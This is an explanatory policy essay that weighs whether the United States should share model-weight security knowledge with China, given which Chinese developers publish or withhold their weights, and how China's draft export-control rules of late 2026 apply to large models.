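# Chinese open-weight AI releases and the unequal stakes in protecting model weights

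## Why open releases change the question of weight theft

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user types. To train the model, a computer repeatedly runs it on enormous amounts of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Anyone with a copy of the finished file and enough computing power can run the model.

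As of October 2026, several leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download. The leading US developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models secret and fear that a foreign state will steal them. Preventing such theft, known here as weight security, requires knowledge ranging from general standards to the details of how servers in a particular building are guarded. Whether the two countries should share any of this knowledge is an awkward question because Chinese developers openly release much of what US developers are trying to protect.

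### What a thief gets, and what a thief still lacks

The American research organisation RAND focused its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* on defending weights because a single file holds the product of nearly everything expensive about a model. A competitor who wants to reproduce the model through training needs chips, data and algorithmic improvements, but someone who copies the file skips that stage. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old and the models have changed, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to run it.

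A thief who copies a model's weights also avoids paying for the failures that came before the final training run, not just the run itself. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the run that produced its V3 model, a figure that left out earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, compares that figure with an outside estimate that puts the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million.

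According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections. The architecture is a poor obstacle because many employees have to know it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

Computing power is a more serious obstacle, at least for the largest models. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the strongest open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. A cost per token applies only once somebody has bought the machines. The thief also needs software that spreads the model over many processors and answers many requests at once, and people who can keep it working. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post, that a state thief could not make money by selling public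 access to a stolen model, because the original developer runs its own service at a scale the thief cannot match. That argument does not apply to an intelligence service that wants a model for its own analysts, because it does not need to undercut anyone's prices.

The thief also lacks the ability to make the next model. From the weights, a thief learns the architecture and perhaps some of the training techniques, but does not get the training data, the code or the staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish the immediately usable capability in a stolen weight file from "algorithmic insights", the methods and design knowledge that let an organisation build one model after another. Those insights are useful only to somebody with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. A stolen file also loses value over time, as it takes less computing power to match its performance. According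 to data they cite, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Banerjee singles out one exception, a model that its developer uses internally and has not yet released. If such a model speeds up AI research, a thief could use it to catch up.

### Open-weight, closed and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. People often call such models "open source", but the developer has usually kept the training data and training process private, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A fully open-source model would also come with the training data and process, so that outsiders could in principle rebuild it. Tse and colleagues treat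 openness as a spectrum, with licence terms among the things that vary.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. Customers send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner, so the provider can watch for abuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. The labels "open" and "closed" fit individual models better than companies. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models scientists use, marks some model families as mixed because they contain both kinds. American firms also publish weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with its gpt-oss series.

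A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but once it has released them, it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's inability to rescind access or monitor use among the defining properties of downloadable weights. Licences do little to make up for this loss of control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it.

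Leaked weights, like released ones, cannot be recalled, which is one reason closed developers worry so much about theft. But a company can change its release policy, so a laboratory that has published every model so far could still keep the next one private. Any judgement that relies on Chinese openness has to allow for that.

### The argument from unequal stakes

All this suggests an argument against sharing weight-security knowledge with China. Little published work addresses it directly, so the following version is a reconstruction:

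1. A developer that publishes a model's weights has little to lose when somebody steals a copy.
2. A developer that keeps its weights secret has much to lose.
3. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights, and leading US developers keep theirs.
4. Defensive knowledge is worth little as protection to somebody with little to protect.
5. The same knowledge can help an attacker, who learns what the defenders check and what they overlook.
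6. So an exchange would give China little protection that it needs, and might help it to steal from the United States.

Step 1 is almost trivially true of models already released. RAND excluded them from its report, reasoning that securing particular copies of a public model has no value. The step does not apply to the weeks or months before release, when a developer's weights are as secret as anyone else's.

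Step 2 is true in direction, but its size is open. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about it. In Commey's model theft is one route among several by which an adversary obtains a given capability. Others are independent development, a competitor's open release, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). If each route $j$ succeeds at a constant rate $\lambda_j$ per year, independently of the rest, the expected wait until the first success is

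$$E[T] = \frac{1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n}.$$

Commey's baseline total for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, which gives a wait of about 1.05 years. The 0.95 figure is an assumption, and Commey does not divide it among the routes. Suppose, for illustration, that theft accounts for 0.35 of it. Perfect weight security would then lower the total to 0.60 and lengthen the wait by about seven months, to about 1.67 years. If theft accounts for only 0.05, perfect security would add about three weeks.

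On this view, a closed developer whose weights are stolen loses a lead, and that lead is worth less when a comparable open model is about to appear anyway. Banerjee also argues informally that stolen weights add little if open models trail the best closed ones by only a couple of months. The argument is weakest for an unreleased model far ahead of anything available, which is also the model a developer would guard most closely.

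The remaining steps depend on three premises that are easy to grant without noticing.

Chinese developers may not publish everything worth stealing, since an open-weight release by definition covers only the weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis of draft export rules from China's Ministry of Commerce, observes that companies that publish weights keep their training data, data-preparation pipelines and training code private. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some training methods may be more valuable strategically than any single model. They treat protecting such methods as an extension of weight security that requires further measures. If they are right, a Chinese laboratory with no secret weights could still use some of what an American defender knows about securing weights.

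Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, argue that a country can share some defensive knowledge while withholding the rest. They hold that the specific measures a developer uses to protect its weights must remain confidential, but see room for joint work on high-level standards and on cryptographic protocols for protecting weights. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The precedent shows that a leader can sometimes give a rival a safety device at an acceptable risk, but not that weight security contains many such devices. Designs for protecting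 servers are also more useful to a thief than designs for locking one's own warheads, because they could help the thief break into someone else's servers.

The third premise, that the two countries fear only each other, leaves out criminal groups, terrorist groups and other states. Any of these could steal an American model and use it against Chinese targets as easily as against American ones. China would then have a reason to want American weights well guarded, whatever its own companies publish. This is an inference, but Chinese officials have voiced the underlying worry. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, from October 2026, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson warned of non-state actors acquiring AI technologies that can write malicious code. The ministry was defending new export controls and had reason to stress danger, so the statement is better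 evidence that the fear is an acceptable concern in Beijing than that it outweighs rivalry with Washington. Bucknall and colleagues cite the two governments' agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency as a precedent for acting on such fears.

### States and companies have different stakes

In these steps, "China" and "the United States" each stand for at least three parties: the companies that train the models, the government that regulates them, and the intelligence services that steal secrets and guard against theft.

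Chinese laboratories publish weights for business reasons. According to Webster, an open release brings a start-up attention, which helps it find investors and staff, and may also offer a path to revenue. Webster also notes that limited access to chips makes it hard for these firms to serve many users while training the next model, and an open release lets other people supply the hardware. These business reasons do not directly include whether publication is good for China as a whole. In Commey's general model, a private laboratory chooses the release policy that maximises $\pi - \chi J$, where $\pi$ is its profit, $J$ is the harm that follows from the release, discounted over time, and $\chi$ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears. When $\chi$ is small, a release can benefit the laboratory even if it is bad policy.

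The Chinese government has wider concerns. Webster argues that it can stop releases but, as of August 2026, had chosen not to, and that it insists on both development and security without settling the balance between them. Two months later the Commerce Ministry proposed requiring licences to export the weights and core private technology of the most capable models, with an exemption for technology already public. The ministry may therefore want to control weights that a laboratory would give away.

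China's intelligence services have yet another interest. Step 5 mainly concerns them, and it holds whatever Chinese laboratories release, because a service that wants American weights can still use knowledge of American defences. An American negotiator would be rash to assume that a Chinese company could keep such knowledge from the Chinese state.

The American side is divided in a similar way. Developers guard weights to protect their revenue and their lead, a motive that RAND describes as older than the concern for national security. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on certain closed weights and on advanced chips. A technology trade association and Nvidia objected immediately, mostly about the chips (FedScoop, *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*). The next administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The intelligence services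 presumably know things about attack and defence that no company does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some of the strongest protections for algorithmic insights will require government help. If the same holds for weights, companies cannot share some of the relevant knowledge, and the officials who hold it may care more about keeping their methods secret than about any laboratory's losses.

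A sensible judgement therefore has to start with what Chinese developers still keep secret, because step 3 depends on it, and with what the draft export rules indicate about the secrets Beijing wants to keep. The next task is to sort the kinds of security knowledge by how much each would tell an attacker. Only then is it possible to estimate what China would gain from an exchange and what the United States would risk, and to ask whether a gap between the two makes cooperation less attractive. The form of an exchange comes last because it depends on which knowledge is safe to share and with whom.

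## Listing the weights that Chinese developers still keep secret

The argument from unequal stakes assumes that leading Chinese developers publish their weights. In late November 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had published the weights of their best released models. ByteDance had not, and Alibaba had just stopped doing so, even though The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* calls its Qwen series the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. Tencent had launched a new flagship and promised to publish its weights. Any assessment of whether China has weights worth protecting therefore needs a separate, dated answer for each developer.

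### Checking whether a model is really open

The check starts with the strongest model that outsiders can use in any form, including through a hosted service. The next step is to look for its files on a public site such as Hugging Face, where developers post weights for download. The files themselves must be available, because a developer can call a model open-weight before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, when customers could use the model only on Moonshot's own servers. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" described an intention until the weights appeared. Moonshot kept its promise, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the upload on 5 November, twelve days after the launch.

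Published files may contain less than the hosted product. In August 2026 Alibaba published a model called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. According to Qwen's notes on the files, the hosted Qwen3.8-Max is based on this model but has more features, including image input. A model normally needs extra trained weights to read images, so Alibaba probably kept some weights back even in its most generous release.

The licence matters least for theft. Its terms can restrict what an honest company does with a model, but nobody needs to steal weights that anyone can download. The terms are still worth recording because they show how a developer hopes to earn money from a model it gives away.

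### DeepSeek kept publishing

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, became famous outside China with its R1 model in January 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (spring 2026), the rest of the Chinese industry spent 2025 trying to match DeepSeek's impact with open models of its own. By April 2026 it was unclear whether DeepSeek would keep publishing its weights. Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, called the company's next release the real test. DeepSeek then released a preview of its V4 series together with the weights, according to its news page (DeepSeek, 2026).

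In September DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that businesses could download it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the licensed material. DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that the update is also open-weight and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among large open models.

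DeepSeek's September announcement also mentions an unreleased model. DeepSeek described V4.1-Flash as the smallest member of a new family designed to scale up. It was phasing out the older V4-Pro and sending that model's users to V4.1-Flash "until V4.1-Pro launches". This product notice suggests that DeepSeek was either training a larger V4.1 model or planning to. Once training is under way, the unfinished weights are probably the company's most valuable file, and they stay secret until release. The same reasoning applies to any developer working on its next model.

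### Alibaba closed, opened and closed again

Alibaba began 2026 by releasing its models' weights. Qwen's public release log lists a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 16 February and seven smaller ones by 2 March. In the spring, however, Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, ChinaTalk reported. In April, Thorbecke counted three proprietary models released by Alibaba. The company still published weights from the Qwen3.6 generation onwards, but only for models small enough to fit on a single graphics processor, according to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max*.

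In August Alibaba changed course again and published the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter model, about six times the size of February's largest. The model belongs to Max, Alibaba's top tier, and noze says the company had never released the weights of a Max-class model before. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, the small model in the same release came under Apache 2.0, another permissive standard licence, and the large one under stricter terms.

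Three months later, Alibaba went back to withholding the weights of its top model. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that the new 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship launched on 16 November and that customers could use it only through Alibaba's own services. Alibaba promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon", but TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* points out that it gave no names, sizes, licence or date.

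Alibaba's best model at the time was therefore closed in April, mostly open in September and closed again in late November. The popular claims that Alibaba is the champion of open AI and that it has abandoned open AI each depend on choosing a convenient month.

Keeping a model's weights secret does not put it ahead of open models. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7, according to Alibaba's charts. Moonshot's own comparison, published in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists 75.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 77.0 for DeepSeek's October update on the same version of the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Stan reports 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for the new Kimi model. The developers published these figures about their own products, and two tests cannot measure everything a model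 does. Still, as far as these tests can measure, a thief who copied Qwen4-Max in November would have gained little coding ability that Moonshot and DeepSeek were not already giving away. Alibaba's loss would have been real but commercial, since it would no longer have had exclusive control of a product it sells.

### Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent and ByteDance

Moonshot has twice launched a flagship model on its own servers and published the weights within two weeks. The Wire China dates the launch of Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded the weights on 27 July. K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern in the autumn. The licence has also become more demanding. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under an MIT licence with one change, which required very large commercial users to display the model's name. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos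 de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the K3.1 Pro licence also requires a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it offers the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has released both open and closed models. In spring 2026 it announced GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model, according to ChinaTalk. By July its open-weight GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank in the global top three on leading benchmarks (Shen 2026, *South China Morning Post*). Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that Z.ai released the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, in August, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

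Tencent, which owns WeChat, moved towards openness while Alibaba did the opposite. In the spring, ChinaTalk described Tencent's flagship language models as closed and available only through Tencent's cloud. By early September, the company had posted a preview of its Hy4 model on four public sites, according to Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*. IntuitionLabs' *Tencent Hy4 Preview* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Tencent launched the finished Hy4 on 4 November and said it planned to release the weights "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). News reports called the model open-source that day, but by Maier's standard the release of the weights was still only planned, so an inventory should list them as "promised" until somebody has found the files.

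ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the simplest and most easily forgotten case. The columnist Thorbecke wrote in April that it "has always kept its models closed", though the claim is safest if limited to the company's best models. ChinaTalk lists Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator, among China's proprietary models.

The table gives the position at the end of November 2026, except where an entry has an earlier date.

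| Developer | Strongest released model | Full weights downloadable? | Date | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, October update | Yes | 10 September 2026, updated 17 October | MIT |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen4-Max | No | 16 November 2026 | None, hosted only |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Hosted from 24 October 2026, weights on 5 November | Moonshot's own, with revenue thresholds |
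| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Yes | August 2026 | Ding and Anderson give none |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Promised; weights of the earlier preview are available | 4 November 2026 | Apache 2.0 for the preview |
| ByteDance | Its closed flagships, including Seedance 2.0 for video | No | Spring 2026 | None |

### Why some developers close and others stay open

ChinaTalk attributes the closed releases of spring 2026 to the companies' need for money. Chinese developers raise far less than American ones. By ChinaTalk's figures, investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, against roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praised open source in policy documents but did not pay for it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", according to The Wire China, but ChinaTalk had earlier called it very unlikely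 that the state would spend the billions needed to subsidise such work. Thorbecke also points to pressure from the stock market, since Zhipu and MiniMax have gone public and must satisfy shareholders. A company that closes its best model can charge for it and avoid a ruinous price war.

Events since then only partly support this explanation. A developer that closes its own model still has to compete with other developers' open ones, and closing its flagship did not get Alibaba out of the price war. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the August model's price as $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output. Qwen4-Max, whose weights are secret, costs $1.50 and $4.50, a quarter less. DeepSeek charges 60 cents per million tokens of output off-peak and twice that at peak times, according to Franzen. When DeepSeek introduced its low prices in September, shares in MiniMax, Z.ai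 and Alibaba plummeted, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*.

Moonshot is the best example of a Chinese developer earning money without closing its models. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in August and was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. These figures don't show whether Moonshot makes a profit. The model's size probably helps Moonshot earn revenue. IT之家 puts the full-precision weight file at about 5.6 terabytes, far beyond any single consumer machine, so most customers will pay either Moonshot or a hosting company to run the model, and a large hosting company needs an agreement with Moonshot.

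Publishing also brings benefits other than sales. Thorbecke mentions prestige, a supply of skilled engineers, and the way free models weaken the advantage American companies are trying to gain by spending on infrastructure. Foreign companies also build on the models. Cursor, an American coding start-up, revealed in March 2026 that it had partly built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

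A shortage of chips is another reason to publish, as Webster argued. DeepSeek's servers went down for about five hours in October, and some experts blamed a lack of computing power. Its September announcement invited organisations with about 2,000 graphics processors to get in touch about running the model at scale. Alibaba, by contrast, sells cloud computing and plans 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. But developers with a cloud business do not always keep their weights secret. Tencent has one too, and it published the Hy4 preview under a permissive licence.

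The remaining explanation is safety. Ding and Anderson describe Alibaba's closed flagship alongside a wave of models with weaker hacking abilities, all following a government proposal to restrict exports of dangerous AI technology. But they quote no explanation from Alibaba for withholding the weights, and the comparison with other developers suggests that safety was not the only motive. According to Stan, Alibaba removed data meant to boost attack skills but still withheld its model, whereas Moonshot published its model after removing hacking material from the training data. If removing the data made Alibaba's model safe enough to publish, safety was no reason to withhold it. Commercial motives fit Alibaba's behaviour better, although the proposed rules might also have given it a legal reason for caution.

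The motive affects how long the current pattern will last. A company that closes a model for revenue can open the next one when the market changes, as Alibaba did in August, but a company that closes models because they are dangerous has less reason to return to open releases as its models become more capable. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy whom Shen interviewed, thought China might come to see the most capable models as too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

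### What an open developer still keeps

A developer that publishes its flagship still has secrets, and some of them are weights.

**Models awaiting release.** Moonshot posted the weights for K3.1 Pro twelve days after launching the model. Until then the weights were secret and could have been stolen, as they could have been, in some form, throughout training. A thief who took them in the final days would have gained very little, because the same file was about to become free to download, but an earlier theft would have been more useful. The same is true of V4.1-Pro, for which DeepSeek's September announcement gave no release date.

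**Intermediate checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves during training, partly so that it can go back if something fails. Developers generally publish the finished model. Qwen's notes on the August release, for example, describe the files as the "post-trained" model. Post-training is the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse some requests. Someone with an earlier checkpoint could redo that stage differently, so checkpoints are more attractive to a rival laboratory with its own chips and engineers than to a criminal who wants a finished tool.

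**Versions with more dangerous abilities.** Moonshot said in October that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the published model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%. Moonshot must have trained that second version to test it, so it had the weights at some point and may still have them. They would be more attractive to a criminal or a hostile government than the public ones.

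It is uncertain how much more attractive the unpublished version of K3.1 Pro is. Moonshot's comparison table gives DeepSeek's October update, which anyone can download, 85.7 on the same test. The unpublished version therefore beats an available Chinese model by about five points, not the nine and a half that the company's own comparison suggests. Even the five-point gap is uncertain, because the test is internal to Moonshot and nobody has independently verified the results. Still, the smaller gap is a reason to measure a withheld ability against everything already public, not just the company's own release.

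Tencent's case is different because the company filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) during training, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. If Tencent trained only on the filtered data, a more dangerous version of Hy4 may never have existed, so there may be no such weights to steal. A defender would then need to protect the discarded data, much of which may be available elsewhere. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but not perfect.

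Reports of misuse put pressure on developers to make these cuts. In October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. An open developer cannot withdraw a model after such a report, so it has to decide what to leave out before release. The more developers do this, the more likely their strongest internal models are to differ from what they publish. An inventory based on public files would then miss a growing share of what they keep secret.

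**Training data, code and practice tasks.** *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the training data and methods of Alibaba's August model as undisclosed, although the weights were due for publication. Moonshot disclosed more about Kimi K3. It published a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including software that lets processors exchange data efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) includes "training code" in its definition of the licensed software, but it gives people rights only over what Moonshot chooses to publish, which may not include everything needed to train the model again.

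Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by improving K3, whose weights were already public, through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high scores more likely. Moonshot says that it used tasks from hundreds of fields and rebuilt the systems that schedule the attempts and check the quality of the tasks. A rival could download K3 in July but could not turn it into K3.1 Pro without comparable tasks, scoring programs and computing power. The tasks and scoring programs are ordinary files on Moonshot's servers that a thief could copy much as they would copy weights, so an open developer has good reason to guard them.

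### Models, downloads or the single best model

Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models, but since 16 November its strongest model has been closed. The company says it has released more than 460 Qwen models, with more than 3 billion downloads, according to eWeek. It has only a few closed models by comparison. Alibaba looks even more open by share of downloads, as Thorbecke credited Qwen with more than half of all open-model downloads worldwide. But that share doesn't reflect how many models Alibaba keeps secret, because closed models can't be downloaded.

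Only the last of these counts is much use for judging the risk of theft, because a thief has no reason to steal the 460 models that anyone can have. The risk depends on how far a developer's best secret weights outperform the best weights available to the public from any source. By that measure, Qwen4-Max offers a thief less than its closed status suggests, at least for coding. ByteDance may have more to lose, but its closed status alone does not show how much. The measure also leaves out internal models, which outsiders can only estimate.

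Confusion about units leads to two common mistakes. The first is to talk about "Chinese AI" as if it were uniformly open. Thorbecke quotes a March 2026 advisory to US lawmakers, which stated that China "has opted to go all in on an open-source approach to AI". At about that time, Alibaba and Z.ai were launching closed models, ByteDance was keeping all its best models closed, and Baidu was selling ERNIE 5.0 as a closed product while leaving some older generations open. A policy based on the advisory's claim would have assumed that none of these companies had secret weights to protect. Soon afterwards, readers could make the opposite mistake by taking ChinaTalk's headline about Chinese companies going closed as a forecast. They would have been surprised by the open releases of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the Hy4 preview before the end of the summer.

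The second mistake is to take a small open model for the flagship with a similar name. In August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, which the company says can run on consumer hardware, alongside a Qwen3.8 model almost ninety times its size. Headline writers do not always specify which one they mean. The confusion is likely to return when Alibaba publishes the smaller Qwen4 models it has promised. Those will be real open-weight releases, but the table's entry for Qwen4-Max should still read "No" unless they include the 2.4-trillion-parameter file.

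## Using China's draft export rules as evidence of what it wants to protect

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed requiring developers to get a licence before sending the weights of the largest or best-ranked AI models abroad. If Beijing now regards those weights as valuable secrets, China has more reason to want weight security than its developers' open releases suggest. But the ministries also proposed granting licences automatically for open-source releases, so they may mainly want to monitor what leaves the country and have something to bargain with. As of 3 December, the proposal was still a draft.

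### From the ministry's meetings to Announcement No. 48

According to Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet of the state broadcaster CCTV, officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 (etnet, *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*, 2026). In July Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had led meetings with AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to their models (main passages quoted by Webster in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*). Two of Reuters' three unnamed sources said the participants had discussed limits on both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

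Later that month, on 17 July, Xi Jinping gave the Shanghai speech that many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that openness was the first of four views Xi offered on AI development, but the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The wording about open source also goes back to a government plan from 2017, before large language models existed, so it is weak evidence of a new commitment to publishing weights. Officials were already drafting export controls when Xi praised openness, so the October proposal was not a reversal of his speech.

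The proposal, Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies to China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the government has revised repeatedly since 2001. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

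The comment period closed on 15 November. Two weeks later, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described the final scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still treated the additions as a proposal. An earlier revision took about a year, from a draft in late 2022 to a final version on 21 December 2023. 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024), in *因时而变*, report that the ministries narrowed or clarified some of the new entries on advanced technologies after hearing from industry. The AI thresholds could also change before they become binding.

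### Any one of three tests is enough

The main entry on large models would require a licence to export a model's "core technology" if the model meets at least one of three conditions:

$$C \ge 10^{26} \quad \text{or} \quad N \ge 2 \times 10^{12} \quad \text{or} \quad R \le 10.$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $R$ is the model's best position in a recognised global ranking.

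Press accounts differ on this point. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), describes the rule as covering models trained on "important data" that also have at least two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. If that were right, a developer could train a very large model on ordinary data and export it without a licence.

The Chinese text does not support that reading. Bloomberg probably merged two separate entries, one for core technology and one for "important data", which is roughly information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal call computation, size and ranking 替代性判断条件 ("alternative conditions"), and ChinaTalk (2026), which quotes the Chinese annex, also says that any one of them is enough. The important-data entry has its own exemptions, including one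 for models in which such data made up no more than 0.1% of the data used, provided that the developer meets several safety conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that a model exempt from the important-data entry can still fall under the core-technology entry.

Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture design, and methods for improving training and speeding up the finished model. Open developers usually publish the architecture with the weights but keep most of the rest private. A company could therefore need a licence to send a foreign partner its training code without the weights.

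The American rule of January 2025 on closed weights, since rescinded, used the same computation threshold as China's draft, according to JD Supra. That rule let developers publish a model without permission, whereas the draft would require a Chinese developer to get a licence for a first release, even if approval were automatic. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that.

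The size test covers more models because many Chinese models use mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model works on each token. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at about six operations per active parameter per token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, according to its name, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. Alibaba would therefore have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach $10^{26}$ operations. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives a figure of 36 trillion tokens for the pre-training of a Singaporean model built on an earlier Qwen. Under the size test, a model as large as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B needs a licence even if its training falls short of $10^{26}$ operations.

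In October ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters. A developer could deliberately stay just below that threshold, but Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion.

The ranking test is the vaguest. It refers to the global top ten in evaluations by mainstream testing organisations, Chinese or foreign, or by large industrial platforms. The possible measures include overall performance, specialised ability, number of user calls, safety and training efficiency, and the list ends with "etc." According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, a model's ranking at the time of export is the one that counts. A model could therefore move in or out of the rule from one month to the next. If a developer publishes the weights on launch day, outsiders may not have ranked the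 model yet.

### Applying the tests to Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. That is 40% above the size threshold, so the model qualifies regardless of its ranking, even though it falls short on computation. But Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and anyone could then download them, according to People's Daily's *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026). The ministries propose to exclude technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes, so nobody would need a licence to send K3's weights abroad.

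The exclusion covers only published technology, so the K3 weights that anyone can download can leave China without a licence. If Moonshot still has unpublished checkpoints or training code for K3, those would probably need a licence because the model exceeds two trillion parameters.

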